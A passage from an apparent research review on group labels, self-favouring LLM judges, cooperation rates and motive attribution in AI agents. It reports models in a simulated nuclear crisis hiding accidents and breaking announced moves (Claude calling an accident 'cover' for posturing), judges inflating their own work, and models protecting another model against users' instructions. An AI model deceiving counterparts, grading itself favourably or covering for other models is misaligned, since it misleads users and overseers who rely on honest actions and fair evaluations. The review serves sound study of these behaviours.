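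The effect shrank in the reworded version and often reversed. Long and Teplica had also stopped reminding the models each round whom they were playing and stopped asking for their reasons, so any of these changes could be responsible. The reminders may have mattered, because Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes mentioned them in its reasoning and treated them as a hint about strategy. In a third study, four real copies of the same model played together. Claude Sonnet 4 gave up to about 2.5 points more when it had its own name and instructions to serve the common good, the opposite of its earlier behaviour.

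Long and Teplica never named a rival developer to the models. In the first two studies, every model played another company's model without knowing it, so the game compares how models treat a supposed copy of themselves with how they treat an unidentified AI.

Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested the question much more directly. They formed groups of 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families: Google's Gemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Nvidia's Nemotron, Alibaba's Qwen and Z.ai's GLM. In one game, the agents had to elect a leader with at least three quarters of the votes. In the other, called Exclusion, they voted members out until only a few remained. In each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others. The instructions did not tell them to form blocs.

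Some groups saw no family names, some saw the true names, and some saw shuffled names, so a Qwen agent might be told it was a Gemma. Others saw colours instead. The researchers identified blocs of agents that followed each other's votes, then scored how closely the blocs matched the labels. A score near 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect match. The table gives the scores for groups of nine with three agents from each family.

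| What the agents saw | Electing a leader | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No labels (scored against true families) | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| True family names | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Shuffled family names | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| One colour for each family | 0.43 | 0.82 |

The agents split along whichever labels they saw. When the names were shuffled, the blocs matched the visible names far better than the true families (0.10 in the election and 0.13 in Exclusion). Without labels, the agents hardly split, so those from the same developer did not find each other by writing style. The models named their own family correctly in only 35% of answers when they had no label. When they had a false label, they repeated it in 78% of answers and named their true family in only 11%.

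A developer's name therefore works as a group label, but in these games it had little more effect than a colour would. Del Giudice and colleagues found no sign that a rival company's reputation influenced the agents' behaviour. But they tested only open models of modest size, and a larger model may have learned more about its competitors.

Labels also lowered the groups' average success rate from 96% to 81%, leaving out the 25-agent version of Exclusion, which nearly every group failed. In a third task, the groups elected a member to answer hard science questions for them. Groups of nine agents answered correctly 82% of the time without labels and 75% with true labels. These questions had right answers, so the agents had a better reason to choose a leader than its label.

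### Models that rate their own work higher

Developers often use language models to score other models' answers. A judge that favoured its own family of models would resemble the Hong Kong students who preferred explanations that flattered their own university. In *League of LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's models gave answers from their own family an average score of 79.94 and other answers 70.94, while DeepSeek's models showed almost no gap. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT judges tended to give higher scores to other models in their own family, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong pattern of family favouritism except when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge.

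These gaps do not prove bias, because OpenAI's answers may have been better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing each judge's ranking of its own answer to a medical question with other judges' rankings of that answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the others did. Even Qwen did this, though its answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias.

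A language model acting as a judge may prefer its own answers partly because their style is familiar, but familiarity alone does not explain the preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that judges favoured their own output more when they recognised it as theirs, and that the preference persisted among the most familiar-looking answers.

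*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison by asking ten models to pick 20 story ideas from a list of 200 ready-written sentences. The same models then judged the selections without being told which model had made them. Seven of the ten scored their own selections higher on average. This preference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks. The medical judges did show a preference without names, but they were reading whole answers, so the prose may have influenced them.

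Chae and colleagues then labelled each selection as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", whether or not this was true. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when the judge thought it was its own. Who had really made it had no significant effect. Compared with their unlabelled scores, judges differed in how they reacted to the labels:

| Judges | Change in scores |
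|---|---|
| Six of the ten, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 | Raised "own" work and lowered "another's" |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Raised "own" work only |
| GPT-5.5 | Lowered "another's" work only |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Lowered both |

In a further test with research proposals, the "own" label again raised the overall score, by about 0.2 points out of 10, but lowered the feasibility score.

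This is favouritism towards oneself, which need not extend to a group. A person who overrates her own essay may mark her classmates' essays as harshly as those from another school. The labels also didn't name a developer. Chae and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Saraf and colleagues (2025) labelled blog posts with model names, some true and some false, and had three commercial models judge them. The name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them, whichever model was judging, so Claude appeared to favour itself and Gemini appeared to disparage itself.

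A widely shared reputation explains this result better than loyalty does, as with Sagar and Schofield's schoolboys. But a judge that marks down another company's work because of a reputation still treats that work unfairly, and a researcher who tested only Claude would have mistaken the effect for bias in favour of its own developer.

### What a developer's name can reveal

Treating agents differently because of their developer is not always a mistake, since developers' models do behave differently. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. Their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Which developer made a model predicted its cooperation rate better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. The models knew only that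 they faced "another player", so these rates don't show how they react to a rival's name.

| Developer | Least cooperative model | Most cooperative model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 39.3% | 71.5% |
| Google | 8.3% | 56.8% |
| OpenAI | 1.5% | 53.7% |

An agent that knew only that its counterpart was a Google or OpenAI model could infer little about whether it would cooperate, because each company's models differ so much from one another. Cooperation rates also changed between generations. OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. A model that had learned from old reports that Google's models rarely cooperate would be wrong about the newer ones.

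Affonso tested the most advanced models only against fixed strategies, such as always copying the opponent's last move, and ran each combination once. The cheaper models also played each other, so the difference in opponents could explain part of the gap between the two groups. It is unlikely to explain GPT-5 Nano's rate, since that model cooperated about 2% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 1% after its opponent did not.

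Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and stayed above 54% until the ninth of ten rounds. It never cooperated in the last round, when its opponent could no longer retaliate, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time. An opponent who attributed Gemini's early cooperation to calculation would have correctly expected betrayal at the end, although Pettigrew's account treats this kind of explanation as a way to dismiss an outsider's kindness. Two models can therefore behave similarly for nine rounds and differ sharply in the last, and knowing a model's name could help an opponent predict that difference.

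Differences between developers also depend on the task. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), when models shared a common pool with copies of themselves, Claude cooperated 100% of the time, GPT-4o 99.7%, Grok 16% and Qwen 0%. Qwen also broke 13.3% of its explicit promises, far more than any other model. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI produced strategies for a cooperation game. With neutral instructions, two Gemini models and Claude 4.6 almost always cooperated with other neutral players, and GPT-5.4 Mini did so 88% of the time. With aggressive instructions, GPT-5.4 Mini cooperated with other aggressive players less than 1% of the time. An agent's instructions can therefore be a much better guide to its behavior than its developer's name, but its partners usually cannot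 see them.

### From favouritism to hostility

Favouring one's own group need not involve harming others. In Lee's simulation, agents could criticise members of the other group or gossip about them, but no model did either more often when the labels became visible. The agents were neutral towards outsiders in situations where they would have been friendly to their own group, much like Weisel and Böhm's football fans.

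Withholding friendliness still harmed outsiders. With one model, Falcon, showing the labels lowered trust between the groups from 0.67 to 0.62 but left trust within each group at 0.67. Lee points out that someone who checked only how often agents criticised or complimented each other could miss this.

Politeness may also mask hostility that a different test would reveal. Llama agents chose a compliment on about 85% of their turns, so an increase in rudeness would be a poor measure of how they regard outsiders.

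Psychologists have long thought that competition for scarce resources makes groups hostile. To test this, Lee limited each agent to two offers of cooperation or alliance in every ten of its turns. The average bias fell in all six models, slightly in some and substantially in others. But the limit restricted the friendly acts through which the agents had been showing favouritism, and the two groups were not competing for anything. The result therefore provides little evidence of what agents would do if one group could gain only at the other's expense.

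Exclusion, the game in which agents voted each other out, produced stronger blocs than the election did. That doesn't establish hostility, because Del Giudice and colleagues measured which agents voted alike, not whether they picked victims from other families. Agents that need to agree on someone to remove may also use a label simply because it is the easiest thing to agree on. The instructions could have encouraged blocs too. Each agent would win ("You WIN the game") if few enough agents remained, but the instructions didn't specify whether those already removed would share the win, so an agent trying to survive would have had a practical reason to seek allies.

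*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that models from several developers protected another model by acting against users' instructions, which is evidence that models don't see every other model as an outsider.

Opposed goals may divide agents more than labels do. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, had two teams of three agents play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In each run, all six agents used the same model. When the researchers told them to seek the highest score for themselves and their team, they cooperated more with teammates than with opponents. The gap was largest for Microsoft's Phi-4 and smallest for Cogito, which also showed less understanding of the game.

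The agents in that experiment had a reason to treat the other team differently, unlike the Kappas and Tilons. Agents that work for companies will often have one too. If the manufacturer and the supplier both used Claude, their agents would share a developer but still bargain for different prices. A test that compared them with a Claude agent facing a GPT agent would have to give both pairs the same instructions to isolate the effect of the developer's name.

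## How AI models explain harmful and kind acts by others

Pettigrew's proposal is about how people explain what others do, but most experiments on AI agents measure choices, such as whom an agent pays, trusts or votes with. A few recent studies have asked models to explain behaviour, or recorded the explanations models gave during a game, and their results seem to conflict. Models that judged a stranger's conduct as observers attributed less malice to it than people did, but models that played rival leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis interpreted an opponent's accidents as deliberate aggression.

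### A whistleblower's motives

In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) gave five models (GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1 8B) a story about a physician who discovers that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never took place. The physician can keep quiet or report it to the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a newspaper. Wu and Dreher compared the models' answers with those of two groups of people, of 125 and 742, from an earlier study. Models and people rated from 1 to 6 how much the physician wanted to do their duty, help others, benefit themselves, or harm and humiliate others.

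The table gives the models' average ratings relative to people's. It also shows how ratings changed when the physician reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet, in the version of the story that the smaller group read.

| Motive | Models compared with people | Change in people's ratings | Change in models' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Helping others** | 1.13 higher | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
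| **Duty** | 0.70 higher | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| **Self-interest** | 0.91 lower | −0.80 | −0.31 to −3.07 |
| **Harming others** | 1.07 lower | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People rated a physician who reported the fraud as no more concerned for others than one who kept quiet, and as somewhat more motivated to harm someone. All five models rated the physician who reported it as more concerned for others. Models and people still broadly agreed on which physicians had the better character, so comparing only those judgments would have missed the difference. Some of the gap may come from how models use a rating scale, since they often gave the top rating, but that would not explain why reporting raised the models' ratings of concern for others and left people's unchanged.

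Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, found the same pattern in Google's open model Gemma 4 12B and in four Claude models. Compared with people, all four Claude models rated a physician who reported the fraud as more concerned for others, by 0.59 to 1.59 points, and less hostile, by 0.08 to 1.71 points.

Asking for ratings of malice makes a judge consider it, so Wu and Shi also tested open-ended explanations of a story in which an insurance employee, Stephan, learns that his colleagues have given customers misleading advice. In an earlier study, 201 people explained Stephan's behaviour in their own words, and 8.5% to 16.3% of their answers, depending on what he did, included a hostile motive such as revenge or a wish to embarrass the colleagues. Gemma completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each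 version of the story, and gave a hostile motive in 0% to 1% of its answers.

When Wu and Shi added a sentence that gave Stephan a grudge against his colleagues, Gemma named a hostile motive in 55% to 93% of its answers. When they instead added a sentence of the same length about Stephan moving an armchair, Gemma did so in only 0% to 7%, so the grudge made the difference. Gemma can attribute malice, but it seldom does without a stated reason. Nobody gave the grudge version to people, so it is unclear from this experiment whether Gemma reacts to a grudge more strongly than they would.

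### Whether the models hide their suspicions

Developers train models to be polite, so a model's answers might leave out malice that it represents internally. Wu and Shi tested this in Gemma with linear probes, simple statistical tools that estimate how strongly a model's internal activity represents something. They put each probe's reading and the model's own rating on the same scale, where 0 is the value for a text that states the opposite motive and 1 is the value for a text that states the motive outright.

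For a physician who went to the compliance office, the wish to harm scored 0.10 in the probes of Gemma's internal state and −0.02 in Gemma's rating, a difference that was not significant. Concern for others scored only 0.05 in the probes but 0.79 in the rating. Gemma seems to have rated the physician as kinder than the probes could detect, rather than to have concealed a suspicion. The probes may have missed information that Gemma stores in another form, and Wu and Shi could not probe the Claude models because Anthropic does not release their weights.

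The models are charitable only toward some actors, although Wu and Shi describe them as "charitable by default". Gemma rated a physician who kept quiet lower than people did on duty and concern for others. In the insurance story, all of Gemma's explanations of an employee's silence mentioned self-interest, compared with 81% of people's. Gemma may simply attribute good motives to people whose conduct it approves of.

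Reporting fraud is also a mostly good act that hurts someone. The two studies are therefore better evidence of how models credit kindness than of how they would explain a plain injury, such as a theft or a shove. The physician and Stephan are fictional, like the characters in the vignette studies. People may be too suspicious of real whistleblowers, in which case the models' answers would be the better guide.

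### Accidents in a simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a player privately assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced a move and then chose one. The chosen move did not have to match the announcement, and both players chose at the same time. Their 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

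Payne added accidents to imitate the confusion of a real crisis. When a player announced that it was considering nuclear weapons, or chose anything more aggressive, the game had a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of replacing that choice with a move one to three steps higher on the list. The player learned that the change was an accident, but the opponent saw only the move.

Accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. Payne had prompted the models to consider telling their opponents about an accident, but none did. Some saw an advantage in keeping quiet. Claude, for example, reasoned that its accident might "provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". According to Payne, opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. He calls this a textbook case of the fundamental attribution error and cites Mercer's work on how leaders explain an adversary's behaviour.

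His evidence is two quotations about Claude. After one accident, GPT-5.2 described Claude as an opponent with "a consistent escalation bias with low reliability of immediate signaling". After another, Gemini wrote that Claude had escalated "beyond their stated intent in four of the last five turns".

### Whether blaming intent was a mistake

Blaming intent is a reasoning error only if the available evidence pointed to something else. In Payne's game, an accident looked exactly like a broken promise, and broken promises were common. Claude escalated further than it had announced in 70% of its moves in the middle of the escalation range and in 60% of those near the top.

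Suppose an opponent sees 100 of Claude's middle-range moves. About 70 go further than Claude announced. At the highest accident rate, 15 of the 100 would be accidents. Even if all 15 were among the 70, the other 55 would be deliberate, so an opponent who assumed all 70 were intentional would be right nearly four times out of five. This estimate is rough, because an accident can lift a move from the low range into the middle one, which would make accidents more common there than 15%.

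The same reasoning supports Gemini's remark about four turns out of five. If all five moves were at a nuclear level and each had a 15% chance of an accident, the chance of at least four accidents would be about 1 in 450. One of the four escalations may well have been an accident, but Gemini was right that Claude made a habit of escalating.

The players also had little reason to suspect that an opponent's move was an accident. Payne says that players were told of their own accidents, but he does not mention any warning that opponents could have them too. A player could have guessed this after having an accident itself, but 34 of the 46 accidents affected the state that Payne had cast as the aggressor, so many of the defenders may never have had one.

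The game's wording suggested that moves were intentional. Each turn, players saw a record of what their opponent had "signaled" and what it "chose", and accidental moves apparently went into the same record. If a nuclear move went far beyond the announcement, the game kept showing it to the other player for several turns in a list headed "significant past deceptions". The game would therefore have labelled a large accident as a deception.

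Payne's briefings also described the rival leader's character. One side read that its opponent was erratic and prone to dramatic gestures, with a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk. The other read that it faced an imperialist power whose leader was obsessed with credibility. GPT-5.2 later wrote of Gemini's "erratic, dramatic gestures and dangerously high risk tolerance". Payne says such assessments "emerged organically", but this one nearly repeats the briefing.

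GPT-5.2 sometimes considered a more innocent explanation. When Claude repeatedly went beyond its announcements, GPT-5.2 suggested that Claude might be unable to "reliably control their own escalation pathway". Payne calls this projection, because Claude was escalating on purpose. He also faults other models for seeing intent behind accidental moves, although the models could not tell whether an opponent's move was accidental or deliberate.

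The models' forecasts do not show a general suspicion of their opponents either. On a scale that put all-out nuclear war at 1,000, Gemini overestimated its opponents' aggression by an average of 55 points, while GPT-5.2 underestimated it by an average of 43. Claude was nearly accurate on average.

Payne may still be right in a weaker sense. Gilbert and Malone count an observer who never saw the situation as showing correspondence bias, and Payne's players did not see it either. But the players did not reason badly, because they could not have known better. To show that models neglect accidents, Payne would need to tell them how often accidents happen and then check whether they take this into account.

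*Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) sets up a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which chance sometimes flips a player's move, so a player who sees a betrayal has to decide whether the opponent meant it. A traditional solution is to forgive a fixed share of betrayals, whatever their cause. In the paper, the player instead uses Bayes' rule to estimate the opponent's hidden intention from the moves it can see. A player that knew the error rate and still blamed every betrayal on malice would be making a measurable mistake.

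Payne could also use the reasoning his players already produced, about 780,000 words, to count how often they considered an accident after accidental and after deliberate escalations. Two quotations cannot show how common either response was.

### What the crisis games leave out

A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that the accidents in Payne's tournament could only make a move more aggressive. Accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In both cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser move, and the game ended before either side could react. The critic worries that Payne's totals make the models look more warlike than they were. Because accidents could only escalate moves, they also made every player's record look more aggressive than its choices, and its opponents had to interpret that record.

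Accidents in the simulation could not make a move milder, and players never chose any of the eight conciliatory options, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. The closest they came to a kind act was returning to the starting line, which they did 45 times, or in about 7% of moves. The simulation therefore provides almost no evidence about Pettigrew's second claim, that people explain away an out-group's kindness.

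The hostility may also depend on details of the game. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a war game in which AI players led two nuclear-armed nations with a long border dispute. League and Dawson expected escalation because of Payne's results. The two sides did carry out nuclear demonstrations, but they avoided war for several turns. League and Dawson then raised the stakes by giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons.

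### Why a judge and a rival may differ

The whistleblower studies and Payne's games used different models and different questions, so their results may not conflict. Gemma's reaction to the grudge suggests one way to reconcile them. Gemma hardly ever suspected Stephan when the story gave no reason to, but it named a hostile motive in most of its answers once the story included a grudge. Payne's players had plenty of reasons for suspicion, including a hostile briefing, a list of past deceptions and an opponent that often broke its word.

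As in the Bayesian example of the spilled drink, a model may start with a low estimate of a stranger's hostility and a much higher one for a declared enemy. The same reasoning would then lead it to interpret a stranger's act charitably and an enemy's with suspicion. This is still a guess, because nobody has tested models on the same act by the same person in both settings.

A model's role can also change its explanation. People tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's on character or ability, which psychologists call the actor-observer asymmetry. In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested six models for it. They had GPT-5.1 write 200 accounts of failures with deliberately unclear causes, such as a program that could have timed out because of a slow server or bad code. Each model explained every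 failure twice, once as the agent that had failed and once as an outside reviewer.

Half of the accounts described two AI agents working together. In 23% to 31% of these, depending on the model, the model blamed circumstances when playing the agent that had failed but blamed that agent when playing the reviewer. The reverse happened in only 3% to 10%. The other accounts described an agent working for a person, and in these GPT-5.1 blamed the agent in both roles 94% of the time.

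These results alone do not explain the split between judges and rivals, because the whistleblower studies also cast the models as outside observers, and those models were generous. One likely reason for the difference is that Li and colleagues asked about competence rather than malice. A reviewer can blame a programmer for bad code without thinking the programmer meant any harm, so a model could be harsh about mistakes and still charitable about motives.

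Li and colleagues also tested models on failures with a known cause, so wrong explanations could be counted as errors rather than differences of opinion. The vignette studies of people had no known cause to check against. In the test, an agent answered financial questions from documents that another program had retrieved. A wrong answer was due to circumstances if the program had failed to find the necessary document, and to the agent's reasoning if the agent had the document. Three open models that explained each case in both roles were right only 43% to 55% of the time, and changed their verdict with their role in 18% to 53% of cases. A smaller model, which the researchers trained to argue against its initial reaction before deciding, was right 71% of the time and changed its verdict in 12% of cases.

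### Benchmarks that vary the actor's social group

The whistleblower studies and Payne's games did not vary the actor's group, so they cannot show a categorization effect. Two benchmarks do vary it, using human groups.

Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, built 140,000 prompts about people who succeed or fail, for instance by winning a mathematics competition or failing a programming class. The person's name and description indicated gender, race, religion or nationality. The model chose among four causes: effort, ability, the difficulty of the task, and luck. The researchers then calculated a score from the probabilities that the model gave each cause:

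*d* = (*p*(effort) + *p*(ability)) − (*p*(difficulty) + *p*(luck))

A model that gave these causes probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 would score 0.4, meaning it leaned towards internal explanations. A high score is favourable to a person who succeeded and unfavourable to one who failed.

Raj and colleagues tested Aya Expanse 8B, Qwen 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They conclude that marginalised groups got less credit for success and more blame for failure, but their detailed results are more mixed. The models often gave internal explanations for failures by French, German, Russian, Japanese and Korean people, and mostly external ones for the outcomes of both White and Black men. When two people failed at the same task, all three models' explanations put more blame on each of them than when that person failed alone.

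A language model has no nationality or religion, so it has no obvious in-group among the people it describes. If it explains a Korean's failure more harshly than an American's, the most likely source is a stereotype in its training data, like the one shared by the schoolboys in Sagar and Schofield's study. Raj and colleagues studied achievement rather than harm and kindness, and they acknowledge that their short prompts have no correct explanation to check the models against.

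In *A Japanese Benchmark for Evaluating Social Bias in Reasoning*, Shiotani, Kaneko and Okazaki (2026) based their test, JUBAKU-v2, directly on Pettigrew's idea. They count a response as biased if it infers someone's ability, character or other inner traits from their group alone, or unreasonably credits their achievements to outside causes. Each item offers two responses that give the same advice for different reasons. In one item, a person who cannot reach a stamp on top of a cupboard asks whether to get help from Mayuko, a Japanese woman, or Lucas, a Dutch man who is standing closer. Both responses recommend Lucas, one because Dutch people are tall and the other because he is nearer.

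The researchers turned 27 such items into 216 questions by changing the order of the responses and the wording of the instructions. The table shows how often each model picked the unbiased response.

| Model | Unbiased response chosen |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, with step-by-step reasoning | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 81.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, without it | 48.1% |

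Shiotani and colleagues suggest that a model repeats biases from its training when it answers immediately and can correct them when it reasons first. Results from the two Qwen versions support this, though the versions also differed in training. GPT-4o's score is hard to compare with the others because the researchers kept only items on which it had already picked the biased response. It also changed its answer to 22 of the 27 items when the wording or order changed.

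High scores on JUBAKU-v2 do not show that a model explains people's behaviour fairly. The instructions define bias and ask the model to find the response without it, so the test measures whether a model can recognise the error, not whether it makes the error unprompted. The labels are also debatable, since the six Japanese speakers who checked the final items agreed with them only 72% of the time on average. The test also largely leaves out Pettigrew's comparison between in-group and out-group. For example, someone who assumes that Lucas is tall is using a stereotype, but Lucas has not done anything, kind or harmful, to explain.

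### The model's own lineage

*Audit Without Verification* (2026) comes closer to testing whether agents excuse their own side. Its agents worked in a chain that crossed company boundaries and had to trace a defect to its source. With three companies in the chain, GPT agents found the source 13.4% of the time when the defect came from their own company and 44.3% when it came from another. For Claude agents, the figures were 42.5% and 59.6%. The difference, which could suggest company loyalty, disappeared once the researchers accounted for how far each agent was from the defect. An agent right beside the source saw the defect arrive in the material it received and blamed whoever had sent it. Accuracy varied just as widely with an agent's position when the whole chain belonged to one company.

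The companies in that experiment were roles in a simulated business, not the models' developers. None of these studies varied whether a model believed the actor belonged to its own lineage. The whistleblowers, students and job-holders were all people, and Li and colleagues did not say who had built the agents that failed. Agents in the label experiments voted in blocs along whatever labels they could see, which gives some reason to expect a developer's name to matter, but they were not asked to explain anyone's behaviour.

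Payne's tournament included three games in which a model played a copy of itself. The briefings he prints identify the opponent only as a rival state, so the players had no evident way of knowing they faced a copy, and he does not compare their explanations with those in the other games. Models did not consistently show restraint against their copies. The game between Claude and its copy reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and ended after seven, while GPT-5.2 and its copy played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear threats.
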